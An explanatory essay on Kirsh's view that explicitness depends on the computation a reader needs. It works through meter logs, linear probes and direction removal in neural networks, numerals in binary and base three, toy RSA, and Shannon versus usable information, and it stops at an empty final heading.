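# When is information explicit? Kirsh's computational criterion and its application to neural networks

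## What it means to say that information is in a system

Philosophers of mind, neuroscientists and computer scientists describe brains and machines as holding information, and many sort that information into explicit and implicit. A digital clock gives the time explicitly. The length of a shadow gives it implicitly, to somebody who knows the date and latitude and can calculate the time from them. This intuitive distinction is hard to define. On one account, information is explicit when the system contains a distinct symbol for it. In 1990 the cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued that explicitness depends instead on how little computation the system needs to extract the information. The dispute began over theories of the human mind and now also concerns artificial neural networks, whose internal states researchers can record in full and alter.

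Explicitness concerns the form information takes inside a system, whether or not anyone is conscious of the information or can report it. Steiner (2005) points out in *Mental Explicitness* that most of what the visual system processes never becomes conscious, though some of it may still be explicitly represented.

### Correlation, access and use

A state r carries information about a fact x when the probability of x given r differs from the probability of x alone. For example, suppose an electricity meter logs a house's consumption every hour. People at home boil kettles and switch on lights, so the log correlates with whether anybody is in. If the house is occupied in 60 percent of all hours but in 95 percent of the hours with high consumption, a high reading raises the probability that somebody is home from 60 to 95 percent, so the log carries information about occupancy.

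Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review of how several fields talk about representation, treat this as the least demanding sense in which an internal state represents something. In this sense, heart rate represents excitement, and green leaves represent past sunlight. Dependence also runs both ways, so occupancy carries information about the log just as the log does about occupancy. The log also correlates with the hour of the day and the weather, and nothing in the statistics determines which of the three it is about. Nor can a state misrepresent anything in this sense. If a timer switches on the lights in an empty house, the high reading is a correct sign of "people or a timer", not a mistake about occupancy.

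Saying that somebody could extract the fact from the log is a stronger claim. A person with the hourly figures can see within a minute when the residents were out by comparing them with the figures for the small hours, when only the fridge is running. A person who has only the meter's running total at each hour must first subtract each total from the next. A toddler couldn't extract the fact from either record. So the claim is incomplete unless it specifies who extracts the fact and how much work it takes. Baker and colleagues say that whether a format is usable always depends on the capacities of whatever decodes it.

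The house may contain this information without using it. Suppose a heating controller receives the log and turns the heating down whenever consumption stays low for two hours. The information now affects what the house does. If the cable between meter and controller is cut, the log still correlates with occupancy and a visitor can read it as easily as before, but nothing in the house uses it. Steiner describes this as the difference between being accessible and being accessed. In *Cognitive computational neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) make the distinction for brain research using the word "representing". Decoding a content from a brain region shows that the information is present there, while saying that the region represents it adds that the information serves to inform other regions. That additional claim needs its own evidence, about effects on those regions and on behaviour.

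Information is used only if it has an effect because of what it indicates. A log of readings that grew so large that it crashed the controller would affect the heating, but only through its size. Usefulness is also distinct from use. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rat looking for food in a maze. The texture of the walls may be easy to decode from the rat's brain but irrelevant to its task, unless it starts looking for somewhere to climb out.

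### Vehicle, content and reader

Four terms distinguish these claims. The *vehicle* is the physical state or pattern carrying the information, here the stored readings. The *content* is the information carried, here that somebody is home. The *reader* is whatever extracts the content from the vehicle, here the controller, a neighbour, or an analyst at the electricity company. For a neural network, the reader may be a later part of the same network or a decoder that a researcher has built. The *required computation* is the amount of computation a given reader must do to get a given content from a given vehicle.

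Many vehicles can carry the same content. A lamp by the front door that lights up when somebody is in would carry the same content as the log, but a passer-by could read it much more easily. One vehicle can also carry many contents, as the log does. Steiner warns that the content an interpreter attributes to a vehicle often differs from the content its physical properties carry. For example, an analyst may head a column of figures "occupancy", but the controller would run the same without that heading. The warning applies to most research on neural networks.

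### The classical view: a symbol for each content

Kirsh opposed the account given by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. In Steiner's summary of that account, a system explicitly represents a content if a distinct physical unit in the system encodes that content through its syntactic features. These are features of form, such as the shape and order of symbols, that a machine can respond to without regard to meaning. In a 1987 passage that Steiner quotes, Fodor identified explicit encoding with encoding by the intrinsic features of a mental representation. Pylyshyn wrote in 1991 that rules are explicitly encoded if and only if some mapping connects the rules, written in a standard notation, with physical states of the system.

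Two toy machines show what the view requires. Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) describes a machine that writes expressions such as "A&B" on a tape. Whenever an expression of the form "P&Q" appears, the machine writes "P". If A means "somebody is home" and B means "it is cold outside", the machine infers from the two together that somebody is home. The expression "A&B" contains "A" as a part, and the machine works by responding to that structure. The second machine is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". It makes the same inference, but the "A&B" node does not contain the "A" node. Renaming the nodes also leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, whereas changing the symbols on the tape changes what the tape machine does.

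Symbols were attractive because they seemed to explain how a physical mechanism, which responds to physical properties and not to meanings, could think in a way that mostly moves from truths to other truths. Formal logic suggested an answer. If the rules for rewriting symbols are well chosen, a machine that responds only to the shapes of the symbols will turn true premises into true conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* sets out this argument and two others. One is that a finite stock of symbols that combine by rules yields an unlimited number of thoughts (about John's daughter, John's daughter's daughter, and so on). The other is that people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, which is what one would expect if both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different order.

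These are arguments that structured symbols exist, and they don't directly address what "explicit" means. The definition is relevant because Fodor holds that symbols are the causes in thinking. On his view, a thought can cause another thought or an action only if the system contains a symbol for the first thought. He summarized this as "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation".

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the example of a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival program, "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark predicted the program's play well, yet no such instruction appeared in its code. Defenders of the classical view reply that only the symbols have to be explicit, not the rules for handling them. The program explicitly represents positions on the board, but it needs no symbol for a rule about queens because it never consults such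 a rule. Fodor and Pylyshyn go further and allow that a machine's entire program may be hard-wired. Some of it must be, since a machine that had to look up a written rule before every step would need another rule for applying that one, and so on without end.

The classical answer is consistent, but it classifies the habit with the queen only as not explicit, even though the habit shapes game after game and an observer can discover it with some effort. The classical view has no degrees of explicitness, so the habit cannot count as nearly explicit. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) uses Kirsh's names for the two approaches: the structural view, in which explicitness depends on having a distinct vehicle, and the process view, in which it depends on what the system has to do to get at the content.

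### Layers, activations and weights

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. While the network processes an input, each unit takes on a number, its *activation*. Each connection has a *weight*, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activation influences the other's. A unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. With incoming activations of 2 and 3, weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and a constant of −1, the total is 3 + 1.5 − 1 = 3.5.

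Designers usually arrange the units in *layers*. The first layer takes in the input, each later layer computes its activations from earlier ones, and the last produces the output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. After that the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss, the weights are the only form of memory. Activations and weights are therefore different candidates for vehicles, since activations carry information about the present input and weights carry information retained from training.

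Suppose the heating controller is a small network of this kind. It takes in the hourly readings for the lights, the kettle and the other circuits, passes them through a middle layer of two units, and sends a command to the boiler. Nobody has written a symbol for "somebody is home" into it, so a researcher who wants to know whether the middle layer carries that information has to look in the activations.

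### Fitting and testing a linear probe

The usual instrument is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the activations with weights that the researcher chooses. For a yes-or-no property it has the form

prediction = sign(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. A positive total counts as "somebody is home" and a negative one as "nobody is home". The weights in w belong to the probe, and fitting them leaves the network's own weights untouched.

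The researcher needs labelled examples to fit the probe. Suppose the residents keep a diary for fifty days, or 1,200 hours. The researcher runs the network on each hour's readings, records h, and uses the diary to assign a label y, +1 for occupied and −1 for empty. The researcher sets aside the last ten days and fits the probe on the other 960 hours. Starting with w and b at zero, the researcher measures the error, adjusts w and b slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this until the error stops falling. A common measure of error is the sum of log(1 + e^(−y(w·h + b))) over all the examples, which is small when the values of w·h + b have the right sign and are far from zero.

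Suppose this yields w = (3, 4) and b = −10. One evening the activations are (2, 3), so the total is 6 + 12 − 10 = 8, which indicates that somebody is home. On a weekday morning they are (1, 1), so the total is 3 + 4 − 10 = −3, which indicates that nobody is home.

The researcher then fixes w and b and scores the probe on the ten held-out days. Only this score counts, because a probe with a layer of 1,000 units can almost always reproduce the labels of 960 fitting examples perfectly, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. The score also has to be compared with a baseline. If the house is occupied in 60 percent of hours, always guessing "home" scores 60 percent, so a score of 62 percent would mean very little. It is better to hold out whole days than random hours, since neighbouring hours resemble each other and a random split would put near-copies of the test hours among the fitting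 hours.

If the score on held-out examples is high, the property is *linearly decodable*. The probe is restricted to weighted sums because a unit in the next layer also begins with a weighted sum, so the next layer could in principle extract in one step whatever the probe can. Kriegeskorte and Douglas report that neuroscientists call such information explicit. Researchers still dispute whether a high score shows this much, and grammatical labels in language models are the test case. A low score is weak evidence that the information is absent. For example, a layer's only informative unit might be near 0 when the house is empty and near either +5 or −5 when somebody is in. No weighted sum with a single cut-off separates the two situations, but squaring the activation does.

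### Removing a direction

A probe reads the activations without changing the network's behaviour. To find out whether the network itself uses the information, a researcher needs an *intervention*, which means changing part of the internal state and checking whether the behaviour changes. For the house with the meter, a researcher could feed the controller a false log and check whether the boiler runs differently.

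Inside a network, one common intervention removes a direction. The activations (2, 3) are a point in a plane, and w = (3, 4) is an arrow in the same plane. Moving the point along the arrow changes the probe's total, and moving it at right angles to the arrow does not. The researcher first scales the arrow to length one, which gives u = (0.6, 0.8), then measures how far the point extends along it, u·h, and subtracts that much:

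h′ = h − (u·h)u

For the evening, u·h is 3.6, and (2, 3) becomes (−0.16, 0.12). For the morning, u·h is 1.4, and (1, 1) becomes (0.16, −0.12). In both cases w·h′ is zero, so the probe gives the same answer for every hour of the day. The later layers then compute from h′ instead of h. If the boiler stops responding to whether anybody is home, those layers probably depended on the direction u.

This conclusion is only probable because the result can mislead in two ways. If the boiler behaves as before, the network may be using a second copy of the occupancy information. The two edited points still differ slightly along the remaining direction, so a new probe might recover occupancy from them, and researchers fit one to check. If the boiler behaves erratically, the cause may be that the value along the removed direction is never zero in normal operation. Some experiments therefore use the average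 value instead of zero, or remove a random direction for comparison. Researchers can also push the activations across the probe's boundary. Moving the evening's point to (0.08, 0.44) changes the total from 8 to −8, and a controller that uses this direction to track occupancy should then turn the heating down even though the residents are still at home.

The cases that follow, from written numerals to language models, raise the same questions as the house: what carries the information, who or what reads it, how much computation the reading takes, and whether anything in the system reads it or only the researcher does. The amount of computation is undefined until somebody specifies the reader. When a researcher uses a probe, that reader is not part of the network.

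## Kirsh's 1990 argument that explicitness depends on processing cost

Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, argued for the process view of explicitness. He writes that to compute is to make explicit what was implicit. For example, the description "the cube root of 125" already determines the answer, so someone who works out that it is 5 needs no further information and only puts the answer into a form they can use directly. If computation does this, then the amount of computation still needed is a natural measure of how implicit the information is.

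### Why words on a page look explicit

Print, most people's model of explicit information, suggests other measures of explicitness. Steiner lists four properties that Kirsh found behind the intuition that print is explicit. Printed words have a definite location. They are movable, meaning that they keep their sense in a new context (except for words such as "here" and "today"). They have a definite meaning. People who know the language can grasp that meaning immediately, without translation or interpretation.

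A shopping list has all four properties. The word "milk" has a location on the third line, could move to the fifth without changing its meaning, refers specifically to milk, and is immediately available to a shopper who reads it. Since the properties occur together on paper, we don't need to decide which of them makes the list explicit. That decision matters for states inside a machine or a brain, which may have some of the properties without the others. Steiner notes that in classical theories, mental symbols have a location, movability and a definite meaning but are not always available, since a specialised module of the mind may hold symbols that the rest of the system cannot access.

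### How the properties come apart inside a machine

Kirsh argued that the ordinary intuitions about explicitness are confused and inconsistent with each other. The heating controller shows how they can conflict. Suppose that the unit after its two middle units computes the same total as the earlier probe (3 times the first activation plus 4 times the second, minus 10) and keeps the boiler on if the result is positive. With activations of (3, 0) the result is −1 and the boiler turns down. With (3, 3) the result is 11 and the boiler stays on. The first unit has the same activation in both cases, so the information about occupancy isn't located there. It isn't located in the second unit either, because (4, 0) gives 2 and keeps the boiler on, although the second activation is 0, as it was in (3, 0). Yet the next unit gets the answer in a single weighted sum, so the information is available without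 having a unit of its own. If the pair of units counted as its location, any collection of parts, however scattered, would count as one too, and requiring information to have a location would no longer exclude anything.

Information can also have a definite location without being readily available. Ten years of hourly meter readings, written one to a slip, fill 87,600 slips of paper. If someone tips them into a box in no order, each slip still has a definite place, but a person looking for the reading from a particular hour will have to go through about half of them on average.

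Movability fails in the same controller. Moving the activation of 3 from the first unit to the second turns (3, 0) into (0, 3) and changes the result from −1 to 2, so the same number now keeps the boiler on. Ordinary computer memory does better, because a program can copy a pattern of bits anywhere, but the copy keeps its meaning only if the same kind of process reads it. The bits alone have no definite meaning, since a program that handles numbers treats 01000001 as 65 and one that handles text treats it as the letter A.

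Definite meaning can also reduce availability. People understand "the bank was too steep to climb" immediately, although "bank" has two meanings, because they use the rest of the sentence to tell which one is meant. A notation in which every expression had exactly one meaning would often take longer to read, as insurance contracts do.

All of these properties involve a reader who knows the language, though this is obvious only for availability. Roman scribes, for example, often wrote without spaces between words, so a word had a clear location only for a reader who could work out where it began and ended.

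### A plain English sentence that is not explicit

Kirsh uses "Police police police police police", which is grammatical English, as a counterexample to a claim that a defender of the linguistic model could make: that a content is explicit whenever the system states it in a sentence. In *Thinking with external representations*, Kirsh (2010) restates the example to mean, roughly, that police who are policed by police also police other police. It has the same structure as "Cats dogs chase eat mice". The second and third words form a clause describing the first, the fourth is the main verb, and the fifth is its object.

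To find this out, a reader must decide which of five identical words are nouns and which are verbs, and remember the opening noun while working out the clause that follows. The string has at least one other parse, in which the second word is the main verb, as in "Dogs chase cats dogs fear". Kirsh remarks that few people can understand the sentence without saying it aloud several times.

The sentence and its restatement have the same content, both are plainly printed in English, and the same person reads both. But the restatement takes less work to understand, which seems to be exactly what people mean when they call it more explicit. So putting content into language is not sufficient to make it explicit. Kirsh also denies that it is necessary. A person who hears a branch snap can turn and point to the spot. Kirsh sees no reason to doubt that the person knows explicitly where the sound came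 from, although words would describe the direction poorly.

### The four replacement conditions

Kirsh did not simply discard the properties of print. According to Steiner, he turned them into four conditions on processing.

Kirsh required vehicles to be easy to separate from one another, rather than requiring each one to have a location. Spaces separate them in print, as pauses do in Morse code, where two dots are the letter I if they belong together and two Es if a pause divides them.

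He also required that a symbol's identity be trivial to establish, both which symbol it is and what it stands for. Recognising a symbol doesn't always reveal its meaning. For example, a driver abroad may recognise a road sign as the same one she passed a mile back but still have to look up what it means.

The third condition is that the reader can read the symbol in constant time and that the symbol fits within the reader's span of attention. An operation takes constant time if the number of steps stays below a fixed bound however large the task grows. Suppose the keypad lock on an office door has a list of permitted six-digit codes. If it compares a typed code with one entry after another, a list twice as long can take twice as long to check, so the search does not take constant time. If the lock instead has a memory slot for every possible code, with a 1 in the slot if the code is permitted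 and a 0 if it isn't, the typed code serves as the address of its own slot. The lock then needs only one lookup, whether there are ten permitted codes or ten thousand.

The span of attention limits how large a single symbol can be, because the process that acts on a symbol must be able to take it in at once. Without this limit, somebody could call the whole list of codes one big symbol and claim that the lock "reads" it in one step. A person can take in a short word at a glance but not a page, and a typical computer processor handles 64 bits at a time.

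The last condition is that the content a symbol explicitly encodes depends on the processes the symbol sets off in constant time. When the lock reads a 1, it opens the door, and this immediate effect makes the 1 mean "let this person in". Opening the door may eventually lead to a signed contract upstairs, but the 1 does not explicitly encode the contract, because a great deal of other processing lies between them. Without this cut-off, a symbol would explicitly encode every remote consequence of reading it, just as a person who knows the axioms of geometry would explicitly know every theorem.

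Kirsh concludes at the end of the 1990 chapter, in a passage Steiner quotes, that explicitness has "more to do with what is present in a process sense" than with structure. He still gives structure a role, since his conditions about separating and identifying vehicles presuppose that the vehicles exist. Steiner reads Kirsh as treating a distinct physical presence as necessary but not sufficient for explicitness.

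Clark (1992) went further in *The Presence of a Symbol*, drawing on Kirsh's work to argue that code and process are inseparable, so nobody can tell whether a system contains a structured inner code without looking at how the system processes it. Steiner reports that Clark also added a second dimension to ease of use, the variety of ways in which the system can use the information. The 1 in the lock's memory would rate poorly on variety, since it only opens a door.

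### Explicit for whom

Kirsh later reduced the position to a relation among three things: a representation R, a piece of information I and a creature C. How explicitly R encodes I for C depends on how much computation C has to do to extract I from R. In the terms of the previous section, R is the vehicle, I the content and C the reader. If k(R, I, C) stands for the required computation, then R₁ is a more explicit encoding of I for C than R₂ whenever

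k(R₁, I, C) < k(R₂, I, C)

The later formula is simpler than the four 1990 conditions. R no longer has to be a discrete symbol, so a pattern spread over a thousand units qualifies if C can read it with little computation. The formula also counts information that a system could easily use but doesn't. Suppose that the lock's program contains a routine for reading the memory slots but never runs it. Reading them would take as little computation as before, so on the later formula the slots still explicitly encode which codes are permitted. Under the last of the 1990 conditions, they encode nothing explicitly for the lock, because they set off no processes in it.

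On the process view, explicitness comes in degrees because k is a quantity. Dennett's chess program, for example, brought its queen out early although no line of its code specified this. An observer can extract the habit by watching perhaps a few dozen games and noting when the queen moves. For this observer, the habit is more implicit than a written instruction but less implicit than a habit that shows up once in ten thousand games. The program itself has no procedure for examining its own play, so no amount of computation it can perform will extract the habit, and k has no finite value for it.

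In the same example, k for the same habit differs between the observer and the program, which is why the formula needs C. C can be part of a person or machine. Kirsh points out that vision and motor control are highly parallel, so a person may grasp a complex structure quickly from a picture but slowly from a description.

His example in *Thinking with external representations* is the statement that, in a right-angled triangle, the line from the right angle to the midpoint of the longest side is half as long as that side. Most people who read this reach for pencil and paper, whereas virtually nobody would draw anything to understand that the soup is boiling over. A sketch with the equal lengths marked makes the claim about the triangle much easier to see. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the sketch shows one triangle while the sentence covers all of them, as Kirsh notes.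 The inequality above compares two vehicles only if I is the same for both.

Explicitness also depends on whether C includes the tools a person uses. Kirsh argues that people adapt to their tools and come to depend on them, and he thinks this is why most young people can no longer do much arithmetic in their heads. A page of figures may encode its total fairly explicitly for an accountant with a calculator but much less explicitly for the same accountant without one.

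### How practice makes a vehicle more explicit

If explicitness depends on the reader, it can change while the vehicle stays the same. Kirsh's examples are wine tastes and musical structures, which people grasp immediately only with practice. A beginner reading a note on the fourth line of a treble stave counts up through E, G, B and D. For a three-note chord, she counts three times and then works out which chord the notes make. An experienced pianist recognises the shape of the chord as a whole, so reading the same notation takes her less computation.

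Practice can reduce the processing a reader needs by making a sequence of steps automatic, by running steps in parallel that a beginner runs one after another, or by storing results so that the reader looks them up instead of working them out. Storing results raises a problem that the formula does not solve. A pianist who knows a sonata by heart needs only its title to play it. Measured by k, the title is then about as explicit an encoding of the notes as the score, or even more explicit. But the title only prompts the pianist to recall the notes from memory.

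If a piece is unfamiliar, the pianist can still play it from the score but not from the title. So a low k for one vehicle shows little about what that vehicle contributes. Testing a reader on many vehicles of the same kind, including new ones, is more informative. The previous section's rule that probes be scored only on held-out examples serves a similar purpose.

The problem is worse in a brain or a neural network, because learning changes both the states and the processes that read them. When a person gets faster at a task, an existing state may have become easier for the rest of the system to read, or the system may have formed a new one. We cannot tell which happened from reaction times alone.

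### A threshold or a scale

The 1990 conditions set a sharp threshold, constant time, while the later formula gives a continuous scale. Kirsh reconciles them by placing full explicitness at one end of the scale and calling everything short of it implicit to some degree. This is coherent, but constant time is a strange choice for the end of a scale of how much processing is needed. *Explicitness with psychological ground* also treats explicitness as continuous, though its three conditions include a structural requirement as well.

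Constant time describes how processing time changes with input size, so the test can't be applied to a single vehicle in isolation. Anyone who understands the five-word sentence "Police police police police police" does so in a finite time. To apply the test, we have to choose a family of sentences that includes it. If the family also includes the seven-word version, the nine-word version and so on, each with one more clause inside the last, the time needed keeps rising and the sentence fails. If the family is all sentences with at most five words, reading time has an upper limit and the sentence passes. Nothing about the sentence determines which family is right. The first choice is also very strict, since people generally take longer to understand longer sentences, and by that reasoning hardly any sentence of a natural language would be explicit.

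The constant-time test can also rank a slower process as more explicit than a faster one. Suppose the lock keeps its permitted codes in numerical order. It can compare the typed code with the middle entry, discard the half of the list that cannot contain it, and repeat. This takes at most 20 comparisons for a list of a million entries and at most 30 for a list of a billion. Because the number grows with the list, the search does not run in constant time, whereas a badly written routine that always takes exactly five million steps does. The test therefore favors the routine, although the sorted list is more explicit by any ordinary standard.

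Simple neural networks raise a further difficulty. A network that passes each input once through a fixed series of layers performs the same number of operations for every input, so it computes everything it can compute in constant time. If constant-time computation were enough to make information explicit, whatever the network computes about a photograph would already be explicit for it in the raw pixel values, and the later layers could not make anything more explicit.

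These cases count against defining explicitness as constant-time retrieval, but a weaker requirement still holds. The processing needed to retrieve one item should not depend much on how many other items the system holds. A lock with a slot for every code meets this requirement, the sorted list nearly meets it, and the box of 87,600 slips does not. Otherwise, explicitness is a matter of degree, and anyone who wants a sharp line between explicit and implicit must choose a processing limit for a particular reader and defend that choice.

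### What to count as computation

"Amount of computation" could mean several things, so a scale based on it needs a specified unit. For example, a lock might accept 1,000 six-digit codes, each stored in 20 bits. The table shows the resources that four methods use to check one typed code. A round is a period in which the lock carries out all the operations it can do at the same time.

| Method | Comparisons or lookups | Rounds | Comparing circuits | Memory in bits |
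|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go through an unsorted list | up to 1,000 | up to 1,000 | 1 | 20,000 |
| Halve a sorted list repeatedly | up to 10 | up to 10 | 1 | 20,000 |
| Compare with all entries at once | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Use the code as an address | 1 | 1 | none | 1,000,000 |

Comparing a code with all entries at once takes as many operations as going through the list, but only as many rounds as a single lookup. The lookup keeps both numbers low but needs fifty times as much memory, and with twelve-digit codes it would need a trillion bits. If memory use did not count, a designer could make almost anything explicit by working out every answer in advance and storing it. The table also leaves out the work of sorting the list or filling the slots. Kirsh likewise leaves out the work of practice, since he does not count the pianist's ten years of lessons as part of the processing when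 she reads a chord.

Kirsh's own examples favour time over the total number of operations. Vision can take in a picture quickly because many cells work at once, however much work they do in total, and a person who learns to run steps in parallel need not run fewer of them. In the 2010 paper he describes the cost of a calculation in terms of speed and accuracy. Accuracy matters because a reader can always save time by making mistakes. A lock that checked only the first three digits would compare less, but with 1,000 valid codes chosen at random it would also open for about 63 percent of wrong codes. So k is well defined only for a stated level of accuracy.

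Experimenters can measure speed and accuracy. In a 1995 experiment, Kirsh asked people to work out the value of collections of coins in pictures. Some had to keep their hands still, while others could point at the coins or use their hands however they liked. People who could use their hands were significantly faster and made fewer errors. The pictures were the same, so the result fits the claim that the cost of extracting information depends on what the reader can do. It doesn't show how many mental steps the hands saved, because reaction times combine the time spent looking, remembering, pointing and keeping track. Kirsh also lists the coordination of inner and outer steps as a separate cost.

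Seconds are a poor unit for comparing different machines. A program moved to a processor that runs twice as fast produces every answer in half the time, but it would be odd to say that the information in its memory has become twice as explicit. Counting rounds avoids this problem in systems that have natural ones, such as layered neural networks, where each layer is a round. A unit that reads 4,000 activations from the previous layer performs 4,000 multiplications, all in a single round.

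Calling a weighted sum easy to compute therefore assumes a measure of processing that counts depth and ignores width. This measure is reasonable for a network whose hardware performs the multiplications in parallel, but less obviously so for a network with a tight limit on its number of connections.

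## Numerals, parity and ciphertext: the same information at different computing costs

Kirsh illustrates degrees of explicitness with the numeral "5", the fifth root of 3,125 and the seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125, which all name the same number. A reader who sees "5" knows the number immediately. To get it from the fifth root of 3,125, a reader must find a number whose fifth power is 3,125. Testing 5 takes three multiplications (5 × 5 = 25, 25 × 25 = 625, 625 × 5 = 3,125), and a reader who starts from 2 will reject three other candidates first. For the seventeenth root, testing 5 takes five multiplications, and the last product has twelve digits. Someone who has memorised the powers of 5 can recall the answer without calculating.

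Which expression is more explicit also depends on the information in question. A reader can see directly from "the fifth root of 3,125" that the number's fifth power is 3,125, but has to multiply to find that out from "5".

### Reading 37 in two notations

The number 37 is 100101 in binary, since 32 + 4 + 1 = 37, and 1101 in base three, since 27 + 9 + 1 = 37. Either numeral is enough to answer any arithmetical question about 37, but the work needed depends on which one is used.

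In binary, every place except the last stands for an even number (2, 4, 8 and so on), so a number is odd exactly when its last digit is 1. In base three, every place stands for an odd number (1, 3, 9, 27 and so on), so each 1 changes whether the total is even or odd, while a 0 or a 2 does not. The reader therefore has to add up all the digits. For example, 37 is written 1101 in base three, and 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 3, which is odd, so 37 is odd.

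Divisibility by three, unlike parity, is easier to read in base three than in binary. In base three, every place except the last stands for a multiple of three, so the last digit is the remainder. In binary, the place values, starting from the right, leave alternating remainders of 1 and 2 when divided by three. Since a remainder of 2 has the same effect as −1, the reader can alternately add and subtract the digits from right to left. For 100101, this gives 1 − 0 + 1 − 0 + 0 − 1 = 1, so the remainder is 1.

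| Question about 37 | Binary: 100101 | Base three: 1101 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it odd? | Last digit is 1, so yes | Digits add up to 3, so yes |
| Does three divide it? | Alternating sum is 1, so no | Last digit is 1, so no |

A reader who can go straight to the end of a numeral reads the last digit in one step, however long the numeral is, which passes Kirsh's constant-time test. Adding the digits of a million-digit base-three numeral takes about a million steps, or 20 rounds if many adders work on pairs at the same time. No method can skip a digit, because changing any single 0 to a 1 changes whether the number is odd or even. But the reader only has to remember whether the total so far is odd or even.

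Converting a numeral to base three saves no work if the reader only wants to know whether three divides the number. The usual way to convert 37 is to divide by three repeatedly and write down the remainders, and the first remainder already shows whether it is divisible. Conversion helps if the reader also needs to know whether 9, 27 or 81 divides the number.

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr built this trade-off into his definition of a representation: a formal system for making certain kinds of information explicit, together with a specification of how the system does so. Arabic numerals make explicit how a number breaks down into powers of ten, and binary numerals do the same for powers of two. It is therefore easy to see from an Arabic numeral whether a number is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two, and the reverse is true in binary. Marr thought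 the choice of representation mattered because it pushes some information "into the background", where it may be hard to recover.

Marr set no threshold for "easy", and his example fails the constant-time test. To see that 1,000,000 is a power of ten, a reader has to check that every digit after the first is 0, and longer numerals have more digits to check. But the checks are simple and can all run at once. Checking that 65,536 is a power of two by repeated halving takes sixteen divisions, and each division after the first needs the result of the previous one.

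Engineers face the same choice, as Marr points out. Electronic circuits suit binary, but people enter and read decimal numbers. General-purpose computers mostly convert input to binary and results back to decimal, whereas the pocket calculators of his day mostly worked in decimal throughout. That makes sense if a calculator performs only one or two operations between keyboard and display, because the two conversions would take more work than binary arithmetic saved.

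### Simon's two kinds of equivalence

In the terms of Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, the numerals 100101 and 1101 are *informationally equivalent* but *computationally different*. Two ways of storing data are informationally equivalent if an algorithm can translate each into the other, and computationally different if they make different operations fast. *Informational equivalence but computational differences?* (Waszek, 2023) traces the terms to a 1970s dispute over whether the mind contains anything like pictures.

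Simon's own example was a rectangle ABCD in which AB is twice as long as BC, E is the midpoint of AB, and F is the midpoint of CD. The problem is to determine whether the line EF crosses the diagonal AC inside the rectangle. This description determines the answer, and so would a set of equations, but most people draw the rectangle and see that the lines cross. Simon hoped that differences of this kind would explain what it means to store something "as an image" rather than "as a sentence".

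Waszek argues that Simon's account characterises a representation only by the operations that are fast on it. He accepts this for mental representations, whose physical form psychologists generally leave aside, but not for diagrams on paper. A paper diagram is a physical object that people can use in many ways, so the account can compare it with a text only relative to a particular way of using each. Waszek presents this as a limit on what Simon achieved. It is less of a problem for Kirsh, whose measure k(R, I, C) already includes the reader C, so a geometer and a child using the same diagram count as different readers.

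### Ciphertext

Simon's definition of informational equivalence sets no limit on how long the translation may take. Encryption relies on a translation that is slow to reverse without the key. In RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but reading the result requires a private key. In a toy version with the public key (33, 3), a number below 33 is encrypted by cubing it and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33. The message 4 becomes 31, because 4³ = 64 and 64 − 33 = 31. The owner of the private key, 7, recovers the message by raising 31 to the seventh power and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4.

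An eavesdropper without the private key, 7, can still recover the message by encrypting every number from 0 to 32 and seeing which one gives 31. The ciphertext and the public key together therefore determine the message, so the private key adds no information about it and only saves work. The saving is trivial when the public key uses 33, but real keys use numbers of several hundred digits, and nobody has published a method that would let an ordinary computer read such messages in a practical time without the private key.

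For Kirsh, the same ciphertext encodes the message fairly explicitly for the owner of the key but hardly explicitly at all for an eavesdropper. Baker and colleagues similarly note that an encrypted file could be said to represent its original contents only for those who have the key and the means to decrypt it.

### Why Shannon information leaves out the work

Claude Shannon's theory of communication, published in 1948, measures uncertainty by entropy:

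H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The information that X carries about Y is the drop in entropy when somebody learns X:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

These formulas contain only probabilities. Suppose somebody picks a whole number from 0 to 63 at random. There is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it is odd, and either numeral removes all of it, so both carry 1 bit of information about whether the number is odd. The formulas have no term for the work of adding up the digits, which a reader of base three has to do.

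Nor can any amount of processing raise Shannon information. For any function t,

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

This is the *data processing inequality*. A reader who has X can predict anything that could be predicted from t(X), by computing t first, so being given t(X) doesn't help a reader with unlimited computing power. Decrypting a message, or turning a photograph into a description of its contents, therefore never adds information, although it is useful to most readers.

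### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, restrict the reader to a class V of functions for predicting Y. Each function f in V must return a probability for every possible value of Y, with or without an input x. The score is the *log-loss*, −log₂ of the probability that f gave to the value that occurred. If that probability was 1, the log-loss is 0 bits; if it was 1/2, 1 bit; and if it was 1/4, 2 bits.

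H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average log-loss that functions in V can reach, or come arbitrarily close to, when they have X as input. H_V(Y) is the lowest they can reach without it. The *usable information* is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

V must also let the reader ignore the input and make the same prediction every time, which guarantees that the result is never negative. If V contains every possible function, the formula gives Shannon information.

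Xu and colleagues' main example is RSA. If V contains functions that process ordinary language, the ciphertext has almost no usable information about the subject of a message, and the decrypted text has much more. Unlike Shannon information, usable information also depends on which variable is used to predict the other. Multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from the product is hard, so for a reader with limited computing power, the primes carry far more usable information about the product than the product does about them.

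### The XOR calculation

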